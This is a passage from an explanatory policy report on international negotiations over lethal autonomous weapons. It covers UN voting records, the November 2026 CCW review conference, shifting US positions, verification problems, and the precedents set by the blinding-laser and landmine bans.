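| 2026 | CCW members should "advance to negotiations on an instrument" | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

The committee held the latest vote on October 29, 2026. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted no (Løvold, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, 2026). The full Assembly normally votes in December, and its counts tend to be similar. In December 2025 it adopted that year's text by 164–6, with seven abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

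These majorities overstate the support for a binding treaty. An "instrument" can be voluntary, so a government that wants only guidelines could vote yes. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that in November supported or were open to negotiating a binding text. That is 65 fewer than voted for the resolution a few weeks earlier.

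### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members hold a review conference every five years. UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the Red Cross said in August that the next one offered "the clearest path available" to binding rules, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. Guterres, who was due to leave office at the end of the year, had set 2026 as the deadline for an agreement.

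Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years. According to Løvold, when the delegates met in Geneva, a clear majority supported negotiating a protocol by 2028.

The text weakened over the last two days. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

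The final decision, on November 21, gives the expert group until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, defended the decision as a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair because the group now has to draft an instrument, not just discuss one, but any member can stop it from finishing.

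The American share of responsibility for the outcome is harder to determine. Løvold's headline blames both countries, but his account of the final night is mostly about Russian objections, and the Associated Press reported that campaigners complained of obstruction "largely by Russia". The American delegation favoured voluntary norms, but because Russia refused, it did not have to decide whether to block a treaty mandate alone.

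The new schedule also gives the Trump administration a great deal of influence. The group's mandate ends in 2028, before the next president takes office in January 2029. Unless the talks run late, the current administration can block any text it dislikes.

### American policy from Obama to Trump's second term

The Obama administration took part in the talks from the start but considered it too early to negotiate a treaty. It preferred to discuss how governments should review new weapons, a subject it had just covered in its own directive. In 2016 it joined the consensus to create the expert group.

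The first Trump administration argued more openly for the weapons. In a March 2018 paper on their possible humanitarian benefits, it told the group that automated functions could let forces strike military targets "more accurately and with less risk of collateral damage". It opposed a ban but accepted the guiding principles a year later.

The Biden administration also opposed a treaty. At an expert group meeting in early December 2021, shortly before the previous review conference, an American official rejected a binding instrument and proposed a non-binding code of conduct. The same preference led to the Political Declaration. But Biden's diplomats were more willing to support texts written by others, and they voted for the 2023 resolution even though its sponsors wanted a treaty. They did not oppose the 2024 resolution. According to the United Nations, the full Assembly approved it 166–3,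 with 15 abstentions, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it.

In a 2025 statement, the second Trump administration called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on autonomous weapons and said the United States remained committed to "shared understandings" about their responsible use. Later that year it voted against a resolution asking the CCW's members to complete the group's work with a view to negotiations. In February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI at a summit in Spain. The administration still says it prefers voluntary norms to a treaty, but it now supports fewer such norms.

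The change is limited, because American officials under all these presidents held that existing law was enough and that a new ban might deprive the military of useful weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that officials have also said the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. A Democratic administration might well vote for next year's resolution and still oppose the treaty its sponsors want.

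### Who in Congress wants a treaty

Very few members of Congress have publicly called for a treaty banning autonomous weapons, and none seems to have made it a leading cause. The Democrats who wrote most of the 2026 bills focused on the Pentagon's own weapons. Andrew Yang, who has never served in Congress, called for a global ban while seeking the 2020 Democratic presidential nomination.

In 2021, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence advised Congress against a global ban on autonomous weapons. Congressional leaders of both parties had chosen most of the commission's members. The commission argued that nobody could verify compliance and that Russia and China would probably not keep their promises.

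Legislators are therefore much more cautious than the voters in the University of Maryland's survey, where majorities in both parties favoured a treaty. One reason may be that the issue wins few votes in elections. Another is that the Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so 34 could defeat one if all 100 voted. A treaty would need many Republican votes even after a Democratic landslide, whereas a limit in the annual defense act needs only ordinary majorities and the president's signature.

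### What other governments want

Russia says that existing law already covers autonomous weapons and that the CCW is the right place to discuss them. It voted against the 2024 resolution because it believed the sponsors were trying to undermine the expert group. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) called that goal "unacceptable." Russia also has an interest in defending the CCW because it has a veto there.

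China said in 2018 that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. But it has defined these weapons so narrowly that the ban might cover almost nothing. Its definition includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they start, that kill indiscriminately and that learn by themselves in ways people did not expect. A munition that reliably picks out tanks would fall outside the definition even if jamming prevented anyone from stopping it. China abstained in the committee's 2023 vote.

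India voted against the 2023 resolution and has argued that a binding instrument is premature, though it was not among the five opponents in 2026. Israel, which makes the Harpy and several other loitering munitions, abstained in 2023 and voted no in 2026. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* lists Israel with Russia and the United States as an opponent of the new talks.

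Ukraine has more immediate reasons for caution, because drones help it hold off a larger army and jamming is a daily problem. In 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, then its digital minister, told the Associated Press that fully autonomous attack drones were "a logical and inevitable next step".

The seven sponsors of the November proposal are among the most active supporters of a treaty. Pakistan has supported one for more than a decade, and most of Latin America also supports one. None of the seven is a major military power, so giving up the weapons is easier for them. Civilians in such countries might also face cheap autonomous weapons that larger countries sell abroad.

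### Verifying software

Inspectors cannot tell by looking at a loitering munition whether it will wait for an operator's approval or choose its own targets, since the same hardware can do both. This makes a limit on autonomy harder to verify than limits on missiles, which inspectors can count, or on warheads, whose radiation they can measure. Governments would be reluctant to show rivals how their weapons recognise targets, and even if inspectors read the software, its owner could replace it the next day.

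Ukrainian intelligence has examined captured V2U drones and identified their onboard computers, which are powerful enough to process images in flight. The hardware is some evidence of what the drones might be able to do, but it doesn't show whether a person chose the target in a particular attack.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who favour a ban, proposed a partial solution in 2013. An army would keep a sealed record of each attack, including the operator's order, and send a treaty organisation a short code calculated from the record. To protect its secrets, the army would hand over the record only if another country disputed the attack. Inspectors could then recalculate the code, which would not match the original if anyone had altered the record since.

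This would work reasonably well for a drone with a radio link. But a jammed munition cannot transmit its record, and the explosion destroys the original. The army could still prove when it launched the munition and what search limits it set. A rule about launch conditions would therefore be easier to verify than one requiring human approval of every target. An army could also fake its records from the start or stop keeping them during a major war.

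Many rules of war have no inspectors, and armies often follow them anyway. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers has no verification system. Poor verification is a good reason not to depend on a treaty for survival, as countries do with nuclear arms agreements, but a poorly verified treaty can still be useful.

### Definitions and loopholes

The September text weakens critics' old objection to a treaty, that governments could not agree on what an autonomous weapon was. The two-part approach also makes the definition less important, because ships' defensive guns could stay in service under suitable rules even if the definition covered them.

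Drafters would still have to define which weapons are banned. The laser protocol forbids weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, which leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs even though these can damage eyes. A ban on weapons that target people would raise a similar problem. A munition that attacks trucks will kill their drivers, but a military could say it was designed to destroy vehicles. The exception for lasers has caused few known abuses because soldiers have little reason to blind people deliberately, but they would have a much stronger reason to exploit an exception for weapons that attack vehicles.

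### Whether a treaty would put American forces at a disadvantage

A treaty's military disadvantages depend on what it requires. Suppose the United States and Russia agreed that a person must approve every target, and Russia secretly loaded different software when a war began. Russian munitions could keep attacking through jamming, while American ones, cut off from their operators, circled without striking. The best argument against such a treaty is that this cheating would be quick, hard to prove in advance and very valuable.

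Instead of requiring human approval of each target, a treaty could limit a munition to a 20-minute search in an area the commander had recently checked for civilians. This limit would offer less protection, but powerful countries would have more reason to accept it. A country that cheated by searching for an hour would gain a small advantage, not enough to decide a war, and the United States could keep the defenses that need to fire quickly.

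Negotiators could protect the United States further by keeping the treaty from taking effect until Russia and China had joined. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, adopted in 1996, cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it. It is still not in force, and the United States is among the named states that have not ratified it. Such a condition would keep the United States from being bound while Russia and China were not, but it would also give each named state another veto.

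### What lasers and landmines suggest

The agreement on blinding lasers is the most encouraging precedent. Governments banned these weapons before any army had used them widely, even though the United States had been developing laser weapons that could damage eyes and a Chinese company had advertised one for sale. The Pentagon announced its own policy against blinding lasers shortly before the negotiations ended. The United States, Russia and China all later joined the protocol, and the Senate approved it in 2008 with little controversy.

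But armies had little need for blinding lasers, since they could disable soldiers in other ways. The Pentagon has asked for billions of dollars for unmanned weapons, some of which would have to work despite jamming. The blinding-laser ban therefore suggests that a narrow ban could succeed on weapons that militaries see little value in, perhaps munitions that keep learning after launch, but it offers less hope for a general ban.

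Anti-personnel landmines were widely used when campaigners set out to ban them. The CCW's members agreed only on limited rules in 1996, so Canada and other governments negotiated a complete ban outside the convention. The ban treaty opened for signature in 1997. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. More than 160 countries did, and together they destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade nearly ended, and recorded casualties fell by more than half between 1999 and 2013.

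Not all of that was due to the treaty, since some wars ended and clearance teams removed many mines. The United States also began restricting mines before the treaty, when Congress stopped exports in 1992 in an effort led by Senator Patrick Leahy, a Vermont Democrat. American presidents have since changed the policy repeatedly without joining the treaty. Barack Obama restricted the mines in 2014, Donald Trump loosened the rules in 2020, and Joe Biden tightened them again in 2022 before sending some mines to Ukraine in 2024.

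The mine ban treaty has been weakest where its members feel most threatened. Russia has laid enormous numbers of mines in Ukraine, and Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have all withdrawn from the treaty, citing the danger from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably come under the same pressure, since the countries closest to Russia would want any weapon that worked against its army.

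A treaty without the main powers could still limit its members' exports, discourage investors and make allies reluctant to operate beside American forces that used banned weapons. It would restrict supply less than the mine ban did, because several of the countries that make the most advanced military drones would not join and the software has many civilian uses. It might therefore reduce the use of autonomous weapons in smaller wars without much affecting a war between the United States and China.

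Supporters who give up on the CCW could try the same route as the landmine campaign or go through the General Assembly, as supporters of the Arms Trade Treaty did. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked that treaty, which regulates weapons exports, at a conference that required consensus. The Assembly adopted it days later by 154 votes to 3. The Obama administration voted for the treaty and signed it, but the Senate never approved it, and President Trump renounced the American signature in 2019.
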